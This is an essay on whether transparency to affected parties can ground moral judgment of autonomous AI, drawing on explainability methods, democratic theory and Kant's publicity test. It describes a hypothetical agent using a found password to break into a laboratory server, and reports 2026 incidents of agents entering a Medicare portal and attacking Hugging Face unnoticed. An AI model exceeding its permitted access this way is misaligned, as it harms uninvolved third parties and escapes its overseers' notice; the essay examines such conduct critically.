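# Transparency to affected parties as a basis for judging autonomous AI

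## The claim that transparency can support moral judgments of AI

Transparency to affected parties is one standard that writers on AI ethics propose for judging AI systems that decide or act on their own. They argue that when a machine refuses someone a loan or damages her property, she should be able to find out what happened and why, so that she or someone acting for her can say whether it was wrong and try to stop it from happening again. Versions of this idea appear in company codes of conduct, government guidance and philosophy journals, and some legislatures have made parts of it law.

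An autonomous system is an AI system that decides or acts without a person approving each step. Such systems vary widely. For example, a bank's lending program may estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, compare it with a cut-off the bank has chosen, and send her a refusal letter without any employee opening the file. The applicant still knows that she applied, that she was refused, and whom to contact.

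Suppose a company sets an AI agent to collect the results of some published experiments. An agent is a system, these days usually a language model with access to software tools, that pursues a goal through a series of actions such as running commands or opening files. One data file requires a login to the server of a small laboratory that has no dealings with the company. The agent finds a password in a public code repository, tries it, gets in, copies the file and moves on to the next item. The laboratory's administrator never applied for anything and receives no letter. Nobody at the company decided to enter her server. The intrusion takes up perhaps four lines in a log of several hundred, so it is not obvious which "decision" someone would have to explain to her.

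Both women are affected parties, meaning people whose interests a decision or action changes. The applicant is a decision-subject because the decision is about her. The administrator is a third party because nobody set out to decide anything about her. The standard examples in the literature resemble the loan case. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) begins with Amazon's recruitment software, which did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way, and a score used in US courts to predict reoffending, which was biased against black people. In both examples an institution makes a decision about a known person, so ideas that fit them may not fit the case of the agent.

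### Black boxes, explanations and written reasoning

Papadouli (2022), in *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, names the ability to learn and opacity as two characteristic traits of autonomous systems. A system can be autonomous without either. A lending program that applies ten printed rules decides without a person, and anyone can read the rules. Conversely, a complicated model that only advises a loan officer is opaque but leaves the decision with her. In practice, autonomy, learning and opacity tend to go together, because the systems people trust to run alone have often learned their task from data.

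A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. A large neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, none of which has a label such as "income" or "missed payments". Papadouli distinguishes three problems with black-box models: their workings are technically complex, the system has difficulty giving a suitable explanation in language that people understand, and even the designers may be unable to explain an outcome afterwards. A loan applicant is mostly affected by the lack of a plain explanation, while the bank's engineers mostly struggle with the other two problems.

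The usual workaround is a post-hoc explanation, a statement of what drove a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) mentions the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results, which is meant to hold only for inputs close to the original. SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the input features, using a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. If the average applicant has an estimated repayment probability of 0.80 and this applicant gets 0.62, SHAP might assign −0.12 to her existing debt, −0.09 to her short time in her job and +0.03 to her income, which add up to the difference of −0.18. Both methods can work without access to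 the model's internals, but they give a simplified description of its behaviour, which can be wrong. Farooq and Iqbal prefer to avoid this problem where possible by using decision trees or rule-based systems for the ethically critical parts.

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes as intermediate steps before it gives an answer or takes an action. The agent's might include the observations that the file needs a login and that a password has turned up in a repository, followed by a plan to try the password. This looks even more promising as a form of transparency, because an administrator could read it without any training. But the chain of thought is itself an output of the model, and nothing in how the model generates it guarantees that it reports what actually produced the action.

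### Transparent to whom, and for what

Transparency is better understood as a relation between a thing, an audience, and a purpose, though people often talk about it as a property of a system. A thing X is transparent to an audience A for a purpose P when relevant and understandable information about X is available to A and is sufficient for P. X can be the algorithm, the training data, a single decision, or the office that handles complaints.

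Each condition in that definition can fail on its own. The information may never have been recorded. It may exist but be protected by a trade-secret claim or buried in a footnote that no one will find. It may be easy to get but impossible for A to understand, or easy to understand but irrelevant. Transparency also differs from openness, because the definition describes a state of affairs and openness is an attitude. A leak can make a secretive firm's practices transparent, and a firm with nothing to hide can publish ten thousand pages without informing anyone.

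In the bank example, an engineer has the code, the training data, the logs and the SHAP values, and wants to know why the model's error rate rose in March. The system may be as transparent as she needs for that purpose. The applicant has a letter telling her that she does not meet the lending criteria. The same system is opaque to her, and it would stay opaque if the bank sent her every number in the model. It would help her to know that the bank refused her because its records show an unpaid debt of €4,000. She repaid that debt two years ago and has the receipt, so this explanation would make the decision transparent to her for the purpose of contesting it, even though she would still know nothing about how the model works.

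The same explanation can leave the decision opaque for a different purpose. If she wants to know whether the bank treats women's old debts as it treats men's, the sentence about the €4,000 doesn't help her find out, even though it is true and she understands it, because that requires information from other people's files.

"The system is transparent" is incomplete without saying what is disclosed, to whom, and for what purpose, and writers fill in these details differently, not always noticing that they do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three things called transparency and notes that different rules govern them. Papadouli separates transparency about the values a system should follow, about its inner process, and about the rationale for a particular decision, and the last includes a human right to appeal. Farooq and Iqbal list four criteria. These schemes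 mostly classify transparency by what is disclosed. The claim about affected parties is more specific about the audience and about the purpose, which is moral judgment.

### Where the claim comes from

The usual evidence that AI ethics has settled on transparency comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who reviewed 84 AI ethics documents, 88% of them released after 2016, and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84.

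The documents agreed less about transparency than the figure of 73 out of 84 suggests. The heading of transparency covered explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and even "showing". The documents differed on what to disclose, with proposals ranging from source code to investments in AI, and on why. Most presented transparency as a way to minimise harm and improve AI, some cited the law or public trust, and only a few connected it with dialogue, participation and democracy. The consensus was therefore mainly about good consequences, and much less about what anybody owes to a refused applicant. Applicants did not write these documents either. Private companies issued 19 of them, government agencies issued 18, and a federation of trade unions issued one.

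The 2019 count is now old, and other counts give more mixed results. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reports two from 2020. Fjeld and colleagues found transparency or explainability in 94% of the 36 documents they examined, but they found fairness in 100% and privacy and accountability in 97% each. In Thilo Hagendorff's smaller sample, transparency appeared in 68% of documents, behind accountability, privacy and justice at 77% each. Papademas and colleagues compare ten reviews from 2018 to 2024. Eight of them name transparency among the main principles, though in one of the eight the reviewers had chosen it before they started reading.

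Corrêa and colleagues' collection covers 200 documents from 37 countries. Transparency was outside the ten most cited principles in 2014, accountability ranked first in 2017, and transparency had taken first place by 2018. Because 61 of the 200 documents date from 2018, any overall ranking is weighted towards that year's concerns. Priorities also varied by who issued the document. Governments cited transparency most often (in 89.5% of their documents), and companies cited reliability most often (87.5%). Civil society organisations, which are probably the closest the sample comes to representing affected people, cited fairness most often (88.2%).

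A later preprint, *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, finds transparency in 82.5% of 200 guidelines, ahead of reliability at 78.0% and fairness at 75.5%. This should not count as independent confirmation, because the preprint appears to reanalyze largely the same documents as Corrêa and colleagues. Both analyses cover 200 documents and 17 principles and give the same figure for reliability. The wider set of reviews also overlaps, though to a lesser extent. For example, Tieto's guidelines and the Toronto Declaration appear in both the 2019 and 2023 collections.

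*Measuring What Matters* (2025) classified 791 measures for evaluating AI systems and found that 46.4% concerned fairness and 21.1% transparency. These figures count measures and the earlier ones count guidelines, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that it is easier to endorse transparency than to test for it.

A tally shows what institutions are willing to sign, but it is not an argument. Jobin and colleagues suggest that transparency may be so common because it is a condition that helps or hinders other principles, rather than a moral principle in its own right, though philosophers disagree about this. *Ethically Aligned Design* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) argues that if an autonomous vehicle crashes and we cannot understand why, we also cannot ethically assess the crash or the decisions that led to it. Without transparency, we cannot examine the justification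 for an action or the principles behind it.

The passage is a premise of their paper rather than a result. They tested RESOLVEDD, a nine-step procedure for making ethical decisions that comes from business ethics. Five teams of bachelor students at the University of Jyväskylä had to use it while designing prototypes. The teams complained, but the required documents recorded their decisions and reasons, which made the design process more transparent. The procedure did not make the product more transparent, and the researchers concluded that it does not deliver accountability.

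We cannot fully judge what a system did without some understanding of why it did it, but the crash argument as stated claims more than this. If a car kills a cyclist and investigators never learn why it failed to brake, we can still judge that something terrible happened. We can also judge the maker reckless if it skipped its brake tests. But we cannot say whether the manoeuvre was defensible, for instance because the car had swerved to avoid a child. Vakkuri and colleagues draw the distinction their argument needs, between transparency of a system and transparency of its development. The development records may be complete even when the car's last second is unexplained.

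Even so, the "we" in that argument refers to whoever investigates, not to the cyclist's family. An engineer's understanding would fully meet the demand even if she told no one outside the company.

### Three senses of "ground"

Those who say that transparency "grounds" a moral judgment may have any of three things in mind.

A constitutive ground is what makes an act right or wrong. If the bank turned the applicant down because of her ethnicity, that fact makes the refusal wrong, even if nobody ever learns of it. Secrecy can also be a constitutive ground, for anyone who believes that deciding a person's affairs without her knowledge wrongs her even when the outcome is correct.

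An evidential ground gives us reason to believe that an act is right or wrong. For example, a list of the factors behind a refusal can let the applicant discover that the refusal was discriminatory, though the list isn't what made it so.

A procedural ground makes a way of deciding legitimate, whatever the decision. If a court hears both sides, gives reasons and allows an appeal, the trial is proper even if the court convicts an innocent man. A lender that explains its refusals and listens to objections may be legitimate in a similar way, even if it refuses people it ought to accept.

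People go wrong when they establish one of these and then assume another. Suppose the company behind the agent writes to the laboratory the next morning and encloses the complete log. The administrator now has excellent evidence that a stranger's software broke into her server. Sending the letter was decent, and it may count in the company's favour when she decides how angry to be, but it does not mean the agent was permitted to break in.

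The claim is ambiguous in a second way, because it could mean that transparency is necessary for moral judgment or that it is sufficient. If the crash argument is right, assessment requires understanding, but understanding might still not be enough. A doctor needs light to read an X-ray, but also needs training in radiology. Much of the writing in favour of transparency shows, at best, that it is necessary, while people hope that it will be sufficient.

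### The argument to be tested

This section reconstructs the hopeful version of the claim from considerations that different writers offer separately. None of the works above sets it out in this form.

- **(P1)** Affected parties have a claim to know what was done to them and why.
- **(P2)** Those responsible can give them an account that is true and that they understand.
- **(P3)** With such an account, affected parties can tell whether the decision or action wronged them.
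- **(P4)** Being able to tell lets them, or others, prevent or correct harm.
- **(C)** So transparency to affected parties is enough to assess autonomous systems and to prevent the harm they do.

"Account" means everything an affected party learns about a decision: that it was made, why it was made, who is responsible for it, and what she can do about it. It is broader than an explanation, which covers only what caused the system's decision.

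P1 is a moral premise that the conclusion does not strictly need. If people can get a true account, judge with it and act on the judgment, then transparency works whether or not anybody owed it to them. The role of P1 is to explain why the audience should be the affected parties, even though a regulator with the same information might judge more expertly and act with more force. Farooq and Iqbal accept something close to P1 when they write that people who interact with robotic systems have a right to understand how decisions affecting them are made. They then qualify the right heavily, according to the decision's likely effect, its complexity and urgency, privacy and security, and whether it is feasible to give an explanation that people can follow. Their phrase "people who interact with" also leaves out the administrator, who never knowingly interacted with such a system.

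P2 requires an explanation to be both true and usable, and these demands are in tension. No applicant could use a full specification of the lending model, though it would be true, and a single friendly sentence that they could easily use might be false. Papadouli notes both that too much information can mislead lay readers and that a provider may deliberately manipulate its explanations. P2 also assumes that someone knows there is something to explain. In the agent's case, this assumption may fail before any question about black boxes arises, because the company has to notice four lines in a log and then work out whose server it was.

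P3 is the step from knowing to judging. The sentence about the €4,000 debt let the applicant spot a factual error, but it didn't let her tell whether the bank discriminates. The account could also include the figures for everyone else, but P2 would then be harder to satisfy because she would have to understand those too. The same account must satisfy both premises, so P2 can't be defended with short, simple explanations and P3 with detailed ones.

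P4 is a causal claim, so it could be false. Most of the guidelines in the 2019 count emphasised it when they discussed minimising harm. The applicant's receipt helps her only if someone at the bank will read it and has the power to reverse the refusal. The administrator is in a worse position because the agent has already copied the file by the time any account reaches her, and the most she can do for herself is change the password.

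## Affected parties: who is owed an account

The argument for transparency rests on the premise that affected parties have a claim to know what a system did to them and why. To assess that premise, we need to know who the affected parties are, which is hard because almost any decision changes something for many people.

A user is someone who operates the system or gives it a task. The refused loan applicant (a decision-subject) and the laboratory's administrator (a third party) are affected parties but not users. The employee who told the agent to collect experimental results is a user, though the break-in may not affect his interests at all. The groups can overlap, since a patient who types her symptoms into a hospital's triage program and receives a place in the queue is both its user and its decision-subject. The general public consists of people whom no particular act has affected but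 who may care, as voters or future customers, how such systems behave.

These groups need different information. Under *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, an AI principle of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, developers and operators should help people in general understand what AI systems can and cannot do, and should tell stakeholders when they are dealing with one. They should also give those affected plain information about the factors behind an output, "where feasible and useful", and give those adversely affected enough information to challenge it. This suits the applicant well. The administrator is adversely affected too, but the agent produced no output about her that she could challenge, and she needs to be told that something happened.

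Defining affected parties as people whose interests a decision or action changes also relies on an unstated comparison. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant's balance stays the same, so the refusal affects her only in comparison with what would have happened if the bank had approved it. But with the loan, she would have paid a builder to mend her roof, and the builder would have kept his apprentice on for another week. By the same comparison, the refusal also affects the builder and the apprentice.

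### The all-affected principle

Democratic theorists face a similar problem when they ask who should have a vote. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for, which is that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because otherwise they are subject to forces they can hardly control. The same intuition seems to support giving people an account, though an account is much less than a vote. Someone who cannot control what a bank's software does to her is even worse off if she cannot find out what it did.

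*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, by the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007), is the best-known analysis of the principle's difficulties. Someone has to settle who belongs to the electorate before a democracy can decide anything. Goodin points out that giving a vote to everyone bound by the laws would include foreigners in other countries, since some laws bind them too. Counting everyone affected is even harder.

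Suppose a town is voting on whether a new road should pass to the north or to the south, and each route would affect different farmers. If only the people whom the decision actually affects may vote, nobody can list the voters until the result is known, and the result depends on who votes. Including everyone whom either route could affect solves this problem, but it leaves out people who had an interest in which options went on the ballot. A railway, or a road through the next county, would have affected other people. If they are included too, the electorate becomes everyone whom any outcome of any possible agenda could affect, which is more or less everybody on earth.

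Goodin thinks this is what the principle implies. His critics reply that people wanted the principle to draw boundaries between electorates, and that on his reading it draws none.

Only part of this difficulty carries over from votes to accounts. An electorate has to exist before the decision, but a bank can explain a refusal afterwards, when there is already a fact about whom it affected. This removes the circularity, but the chain of effects is as long as before and still includes the builder, who lost a job because of the refusal. To explain why, the bank would have to tell him about the applicant's debts, which would wrong the applicant. So cost is not the only objection to a very wide circle of recipients.

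The same circularity arises when people want an account in advance. A bank can publish its lending criteria before anyone applies, and it knows that its refusals will go to applicants. A company that deploys an agent can't identify the affected people beforehand, because the agent chooses its own steps and could affect nearly anyone with a computer on the internet.

### Narrowing the circle

Most replies to the difficulty try to make the set of affected parties smaller. Robert Dahl, another theorist of democracy, denied that people could claim inclusion in a decision that does not significantly affect their interests, and Warren's statement of the principle also includes the word "significantly". This threshold excludes the apprentice and probably the builder. It is vague, but so are many thresholds that people use. A more serious weakness is that it can miss harms that are large in total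 but small for each person, as with food prices below.

Another approach is to include everyone affected but give them different weights. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, describes two versions of the principle. One gives all affected people an equal chance to take part regardless of their stakes, and the other gives each person influence in proportion to what she has at stake. He thinks the second fits better if democracy is a method of aggregating interests. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, discuss how such weights should work. Weighted votes would be awkward to administer, but it is easy to give people more or less detailed accounts depending on their stakes. The bank can tell the applicant specifically why it refused her and give everyone else yearly figures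 on how many people it refuses and why.

Rights give a clearer test than interests of who is owed an account. The administrator has a right to keep strangers out of her server, so she is owed an account even if the file the agent copied was worthless. The builder had no right to the roofing job and is not owed one. The test must cover anyone whose rights the decision could have violated, because the applicant may need the account to find out whether the bank discriminated against her.

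Some theorists would count as affected only the people whom a decision binds or coerces. This test works tolerably for decision-subjects, such as the applicant who has to live with the bank's decision, but badly for third parties. It would exclude the administrator because the agent gave her no orders and imposed no rule on her, even though she has a stronger complaint than most.

In *Defining the demos*, Saunders rejects the search for affected people altogether. In his view, democratic procedures express the agency of a people, so only agents can have a vote, which excludes some beings that have interests. Outsiders are protected by limits on what a group may do, much as an individual may run her own life as long as she does not injure others. The equivalent for autonomous systems would be to forbid an AI agent to use passwords it happens to find. That is surely the better protection, but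 it doesn't settle who should be told when the agent uses a password anyway. The restriction to agents is also more convincing for votes than for accounts, because nobody can cast a meaningful vote for a newborn, but a doctor can explain a decision about the newborn to her parents.

A workable rule combines parts of several of these replies. A person has a claim to an individual account when a decision or action put one of her rights or important interests at stake, and everyone else it affects has a claim to general information at most. Under this rule, the applicant and the administrator both have a claim to an individual account. Some people will think the rule too generous in borderline cases. For example, if a shopping site's ranking program moves a small seller from the first page to the ninth, she has a claim to an individual account because her livelihood is at stake, even though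 she had no right to be on the first page.

### Coeckelbergh's argument from the receiving end

A boundary shows who might have a claim to an account, but not why. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh offers a reason based on the position of the person acted upon.

He begins with two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle. A person is responsible for an action if she controls it and knows what she is doing. Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument she is using. A judge who relies on a program's estimate of reoffending without knowing how the program makes such estimates is ignorant in this way, so in a sense she does not know what she is doing. This already gives her a reason to want an explainable system, but the reason concerns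 only her own understanding. It would be fully satisfied if she understood the program perfectly and never told the defendant anything.

Coeckelbergh therefore adds that people are responsible not only *for* things but also *to* someone, whom he calls the responsibility patient. The responsible person is answerable to the patient and should be able to give reasons when the patient reasonably asks "Why?" A judge who cannot explain her decision fails both because she doesn't know what she is doing and because she cannot answer the defendant.

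Coeckelbergh assumes throughout that only humans can be responsible, since AI systems lack freedom and awareness. So the people who develop and use the system owe an answer, and the system's technical explainability matters because it helps them give one. If the laboratory's administrator received an apology that the agent wrote by itself, the company would still owe her an answer. He does not require a complete causal history, because people seldom give one another complete explanations and he thinks we should probably not ask more of those who use AI than of anyone else. They have to pick out what the other person wants and needs to know, and he suggests that they find this out by asking people who might be affected.

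The argument explains why an engineer's private understanding isn't enough, which the crash argument left out. Its weak point is the move from being affected to being entitled to ask. A baker who loses half her customers to a better bakery that opens across the street is badly affected, and she may well ask why it had to open there, but its owner doesn't owe her his reasons. Coeckelbergh writes of someone who "rightfully and reasonably" asks, and his argument depends on those two words, but the paper doesn't explain when they apply. The case is strongest for people to whom somebody has directly done something, such as refusing them a loan or entering their server. But he also includes people who are remotely affected. After a plane crash, his list includes the passengers, their families and friends, the staff and the airline's managers, and it ends with "and so on". This is Goodin's problem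 again, because the argument needs a limit, such as important interests or rights, and doesn't supply one. Whether decision-subjects have an enforceable right to reasons is a separate question.

### When someone else has to receive the account

Many affected parties cannot ask "Why?" Coeckelbergh notes that responsibility patients may include animals, but that only humans ask for and understand explanations, so humans may have to demand them on behalf of others. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, likewise write of being answerable to "non-human others". They value the concept of responsibility partly because it can bring order to situations that involve an unclear number of parties and enormous spans of time and space. How well a representative can act for these parties varies considerably by case.

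When a hospital's program gives the last intensive-care cot to another newborn, the parents of the infant who was passed over receive the account on the infant's behalf. They can check it and complain, and they usually want what is good for their child. Parents are much worse representatives when a child-protection program has flagged the family as dangerous, because the account is then partly about them, and a guardian from outside the family should receive it. If the hospital keeps the record, the child can read it at eighteen and judge for herself whether her parents were right to accept the decision, but by then it is too late for her response to affect it.

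Animals cannot understand an account of a decision that affects them. Suppose an automated barn cuts a cow's feed because a sensor has misread her weight. A vet or a welfare inspector would be a better person to receive the account than the farmer, who runs the system and saves money on the feed. The inspector can find the error and have the feed restored, so the account still works as evidence. But if giving reasons is a way of respecting somebody who can weigh them, no account can show the cow that respect, however good the inspector is. It seems more accurate to say that the farmer owes the cow decent treatment and owes the inspector an account of it. On that view, giving the account to the inspector does not deprive the cow of anything she could have had.

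People not yet born can't choose a representative or correct one. A program that sets how fast a region pumps its groundwater affects those who will live there in eighty years. An official for future generations could receive the account today and object to it, but she would have to guess what they will value. It is also unclear whether such people have a complaint. A water policy influences who moves to the region, and so who meets whom and which children are born. Some people who inherit dry wells would never have existed under a more careful policy, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. An archive would at least let later inhabitants learn who emptied the wells and why, though everyone who could answer their questions would be dead.

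Coeckelbergh's example of a remote effect is a trading algorithm whose developer knows nothing about the people who face higher food prices because of its transactions. If such a system added five cents a year to the food bills of 20 million people, together they would lose €1 million a year, but each would lose less than the cost of posting them a letter about it. If we judge significance person by person, nobody has a claim to an account of this million-euro harm. Letting a consumer authority receive the account for all of them would fix this weakness in the threshold. The authority would handle the account better than any shopper could, because the harm is visible only in the total. The poorest households may bear a larger burden, which the average may hide.

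In the last case, a job-advertising system never shows a vacancy to a competent adult, a woman of 58 who would have applied for it. She could understand an explanation and would probably have a response to it. But as Coeckelbergh remarks, people may not even know *that* AI is doing things, for example in the background of an app. He describes answerability as one person asking and another replying, and this woman has no reason to ask, so she needs someone with a duty to tell her without being asked. A regulator can inspect the system's figures for her, but the loss is greater than in the infant's case because she could have received the account herself.

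### Affected parties whom nobody named beforehand

AI agents make this last situation common. A bank that uses a lending program has each applicant's name and address before it decides anything, but which third parties an agent affects depends on the steps it takes. Two events of 2026 show how this can happen.

An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. On 18 June US time (early 19 June in Canberra), it opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal is mostly used by researchers who want aggregate figures. Nobody had intended to affect Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and for almost two months neither OpenAI nor the agency seems to have known what had happened. The government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent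 hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of past model activity, which began after the July attack on Hugging Face. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

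OpenAI attributed the delay between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, which also reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint. Some checking was reasonable because the company had to establish what the agent had opened, which also determined who was affected. Its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. If it had not, Services Australia was owed an individual account. Writing to every patient about files that did not concern them would have been pointless, so the government could receive a general account on their behalf.

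Albanese also named three other public websites that OpenAI's models might have interacted with, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's. His deputy, Richard Marles, then said these interactions appeared entirely normal and had involved only public information. So an agent can visit a site without meaningfully affecting its owner, but someone had to examine each visit to find that out.

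Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had likely carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If an official had asked OpenAI on 17 July to list everyone its agents had harmed that month, an honest list could have left out Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

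An operator cannot inform people it does not know it has affected. This limits P2, the premise that those responsible can give affected parties a true and usable account, and better explanations of the model's behaviour would not remove the limit. But ignorance excuses an operator only up to a point. OpenAI's records of past runs were enough to reveal the Medicare breach once the company searched them, but it did not do so in June and July. A duty to inform affected people therefore achieves little unless operators also have a duty to look for them.

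TechRadar counts 84 days between the breach and the email, and by its dates, 54 of them had passed before OpenAI discovered anything. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have covered only the remaining 30. Such a deadline would also be easiest to meet for a company that never reviewed its old runs, because that company would never discover anything to report.

Australia has moved towards such a deadline, though perhaps less far than the headlines suggest. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported on 10 November that the government would require companies to report breaches, under legislation it plans to introduce in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the underlying recommendation was only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety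 reporting", and that the government kept the review's findings unpublished. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that for now they could decide for themselves whether to tell anyone.

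## The publicity test: whether an act could be openly declared to those it affects

A duty to report breaches would give affected people an account after the event, whereas the publicity test can be applied to an aim before anyone acts on it. Under this test, an act is wrong if the person performing it could not openly declare her aim without defeating it. Suppose the company behind the agent that entered the laboratory's server had to announce, "Our software will log in with any password it finds." Every laboratory that read the announcement would change its exposed passwords, and the plan would fail. But the bank can announce that it refuses applicants with unpaid debts and go on refusing them.

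The publicity test is the best chance of showing that transparency is a constitutive ground, meaning part of what makes an act right. On the alternative view, the need for secrecy is only evidence that the act is wrong for other reasons.

### Kant's two formulas

Immanuel Kant proposed the test in 1795, in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, his essay on how states could end war. He held that actions that concern other people's rights are wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, including what she will do, in which circumstances, and for what purpose. One of Kant's examples is a state that promises to help an ally but intends to break the promise if its own survival depends on it. If the state announced that intention, other states would avoid an alliance with it, so Kant concludes that the maxim is illegitimate.

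Kant gives two reasons for the formula and runs them together. The first is that we can conceive of justice only as something publicly known, so a claim that would fail if others heard of it was never a claim of right. On this argument, being fit for publicity is part of being just. The second is that if I can foresee that everyone would oppose my aim on hearing of it, without knowing anything about their particular tastes or interests, then Kant thought they could only be opposing it because it threatens all of them with injustice. On this argument, the injustice comes first and creates the need for secrecy.

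Only the first reason supports a constitutive ground, but Kant's examples mostly rely on the second. Even the first reason requires only that an aim *could* be public, so it doesn't show that anyone has to disclose anything.

Kant also warned that an aim can pass the test and still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. A ruler whom nobody can resist can safely announce that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims pass. Kant thought that a large state could not openly plan to swallow a small neighbour, because other small states would unite against it. But if the large state knows that nobody will intervene, it can announce the plan and carry it out, even though the neighbour is no better off.

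Kant's second, affirmative formula concerns maxims that need publicity to achieve their aims. He claimed that all such maxims agree with both right and politics. He reasoned that if an aim can succeed only when the public knows about it, it must fit the public's general end, happiness, and must respect people's rights, because otherwise they would distrust it. A vaccination campaign is an example, since it achieves nothing unless people hear about it and turn up.

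But a gang that intends to burn down the shop of anyone who testifies against it also needs publicity, because its threat works only if people know about it. Kant's remark about distrust suggests that the formula covers only aims that need the public's trust, which would exclude the gang because it needs the public's fear. The formula would still cover a boycott that a town's residents organise against shops owned by an ethnic minority, since the boycott needs publicity and needs the residents to trust one another to keep to it. To exclude the boycott, we have to count the shopkeepers as part of the public and require that the aim be acceptable to them too. That requirement excludes the boycott by itself, so the need for publicity adds little. Kant left the formula's further development for another occasion.

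### How much someone has to declare

Another problem with the negative formula is that its result can depend on how specifically the maxim is stated. If the police had to announce that they would raid certain mafiosi's houses on Tuesday, the mafiosi would leave on Monday. "Raid these houses on Tuesday" therefore fails the test, but "Raid houses without warning when a judge has approved it" passes, although both may describe the same raid. The philosopher David Luban, whose 1996 work on the publicity principle is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the risk of self-defeat grows as the maxim becomes more specific. Kant did not say how specific the maxim should be.

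This lets people get a secret policy past the test by describing it more generally. Suppose that courts aim to keep the peace, but hide this because people accept verdicts more readily when they believe the aim is justice. The courts could not announce this policy without defeating it, but they could announce that an institution should let people think it is pursuing one legitimate goal when that is the best way to pursue another. That principle is abstract enough to publish, and it permits the same deception.

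Luban suggests changing the test so that the defeat of an aim counts against it only if people resist it at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The mafiosi have no such grounds for hiding, but the laboratories are entitled to change their passwords.

The repair is sensible, but it weakens the case for a constitutive ground. Some online lenders consider how fast applicants scroll and whether they capitalize correctly, because these habits correlate with repayment. If a lender announced this, applicants would scroll more slowly and mind their capitals, making the signals useless. Most would do so to get the loan, which isn't evidence of injustice. But an applicant who learned the language as an adult might object that her capitalization has no bearing on whether she pays her debts. To decide whether her resistance counts, we must already have a view about whether the lender treats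 her unfairly. The repaired test can help us notice the unfairness, but it can't be what makes the practice unfair.

Kant's test is also hypothetical. On the encyclopedia's reading, its audience is an ideal, rational public, so nobody has to tell real people anything. For example, an authority may refuse to confirm that a document exists because confirming it would reveal the contents. Each refusal conceals something, but the authority can publish its refusal policy and let others check how it applies the policy.

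Luban defends actual disclosure on the practical ground that the best way to make officials choose policies that could withstand publicity is to make publicity more likely. This seems right, since people who only imagine an audience tend to imagine a friendly one. *Making the Ideal Real*, an article on Kant's moral philosophy, goes further and argues that, for Kant, we have a moral duty not to keep our maxims secret, because openness about them makes moral progress possible.

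Actual disclosure comes in degrees too. Luban distinguishes between each person knowing something, each also knowing that the others know it, and open debate about it. If a lender wrote privately to every refused applicant about the capital letters, each could correct her own spelling, and if they also knew about one another, they could complain together.

### Rawls, Bok, Scanlon and Habermas

John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice, the principles by which a society arranges its main institutions. Everyone should be able to know the principles and know that everyone else knows them. The principles must not depend on anyone's ignorance to work, they must be clear enough for people to know what to do, and others must be able to verify, at least roughly, how far people comply. A rule that banks should lend so as to maximise welfare would fail this condition because nobody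 can measure welfare accurately, but a rule that repayments may not exceed 40% of an applicant's income would pass.

Rawls holds that institutions should be just and that everyone should recognise that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three arguments for this. First, people can freely identify with the constraints on their lives only if they know what those constraints are. Second, citizens who see one another complying share a good, as the players in an orchestra do when they can hear each other. Third, people more readily support institutions that they see to be just, which makes the institutions last longer. The third argument treats openness as a means, but the first two treat it as part of a good society. They apply to institutions and their principles, so it does not follow from them that a single undisclosed refusal is wrong.

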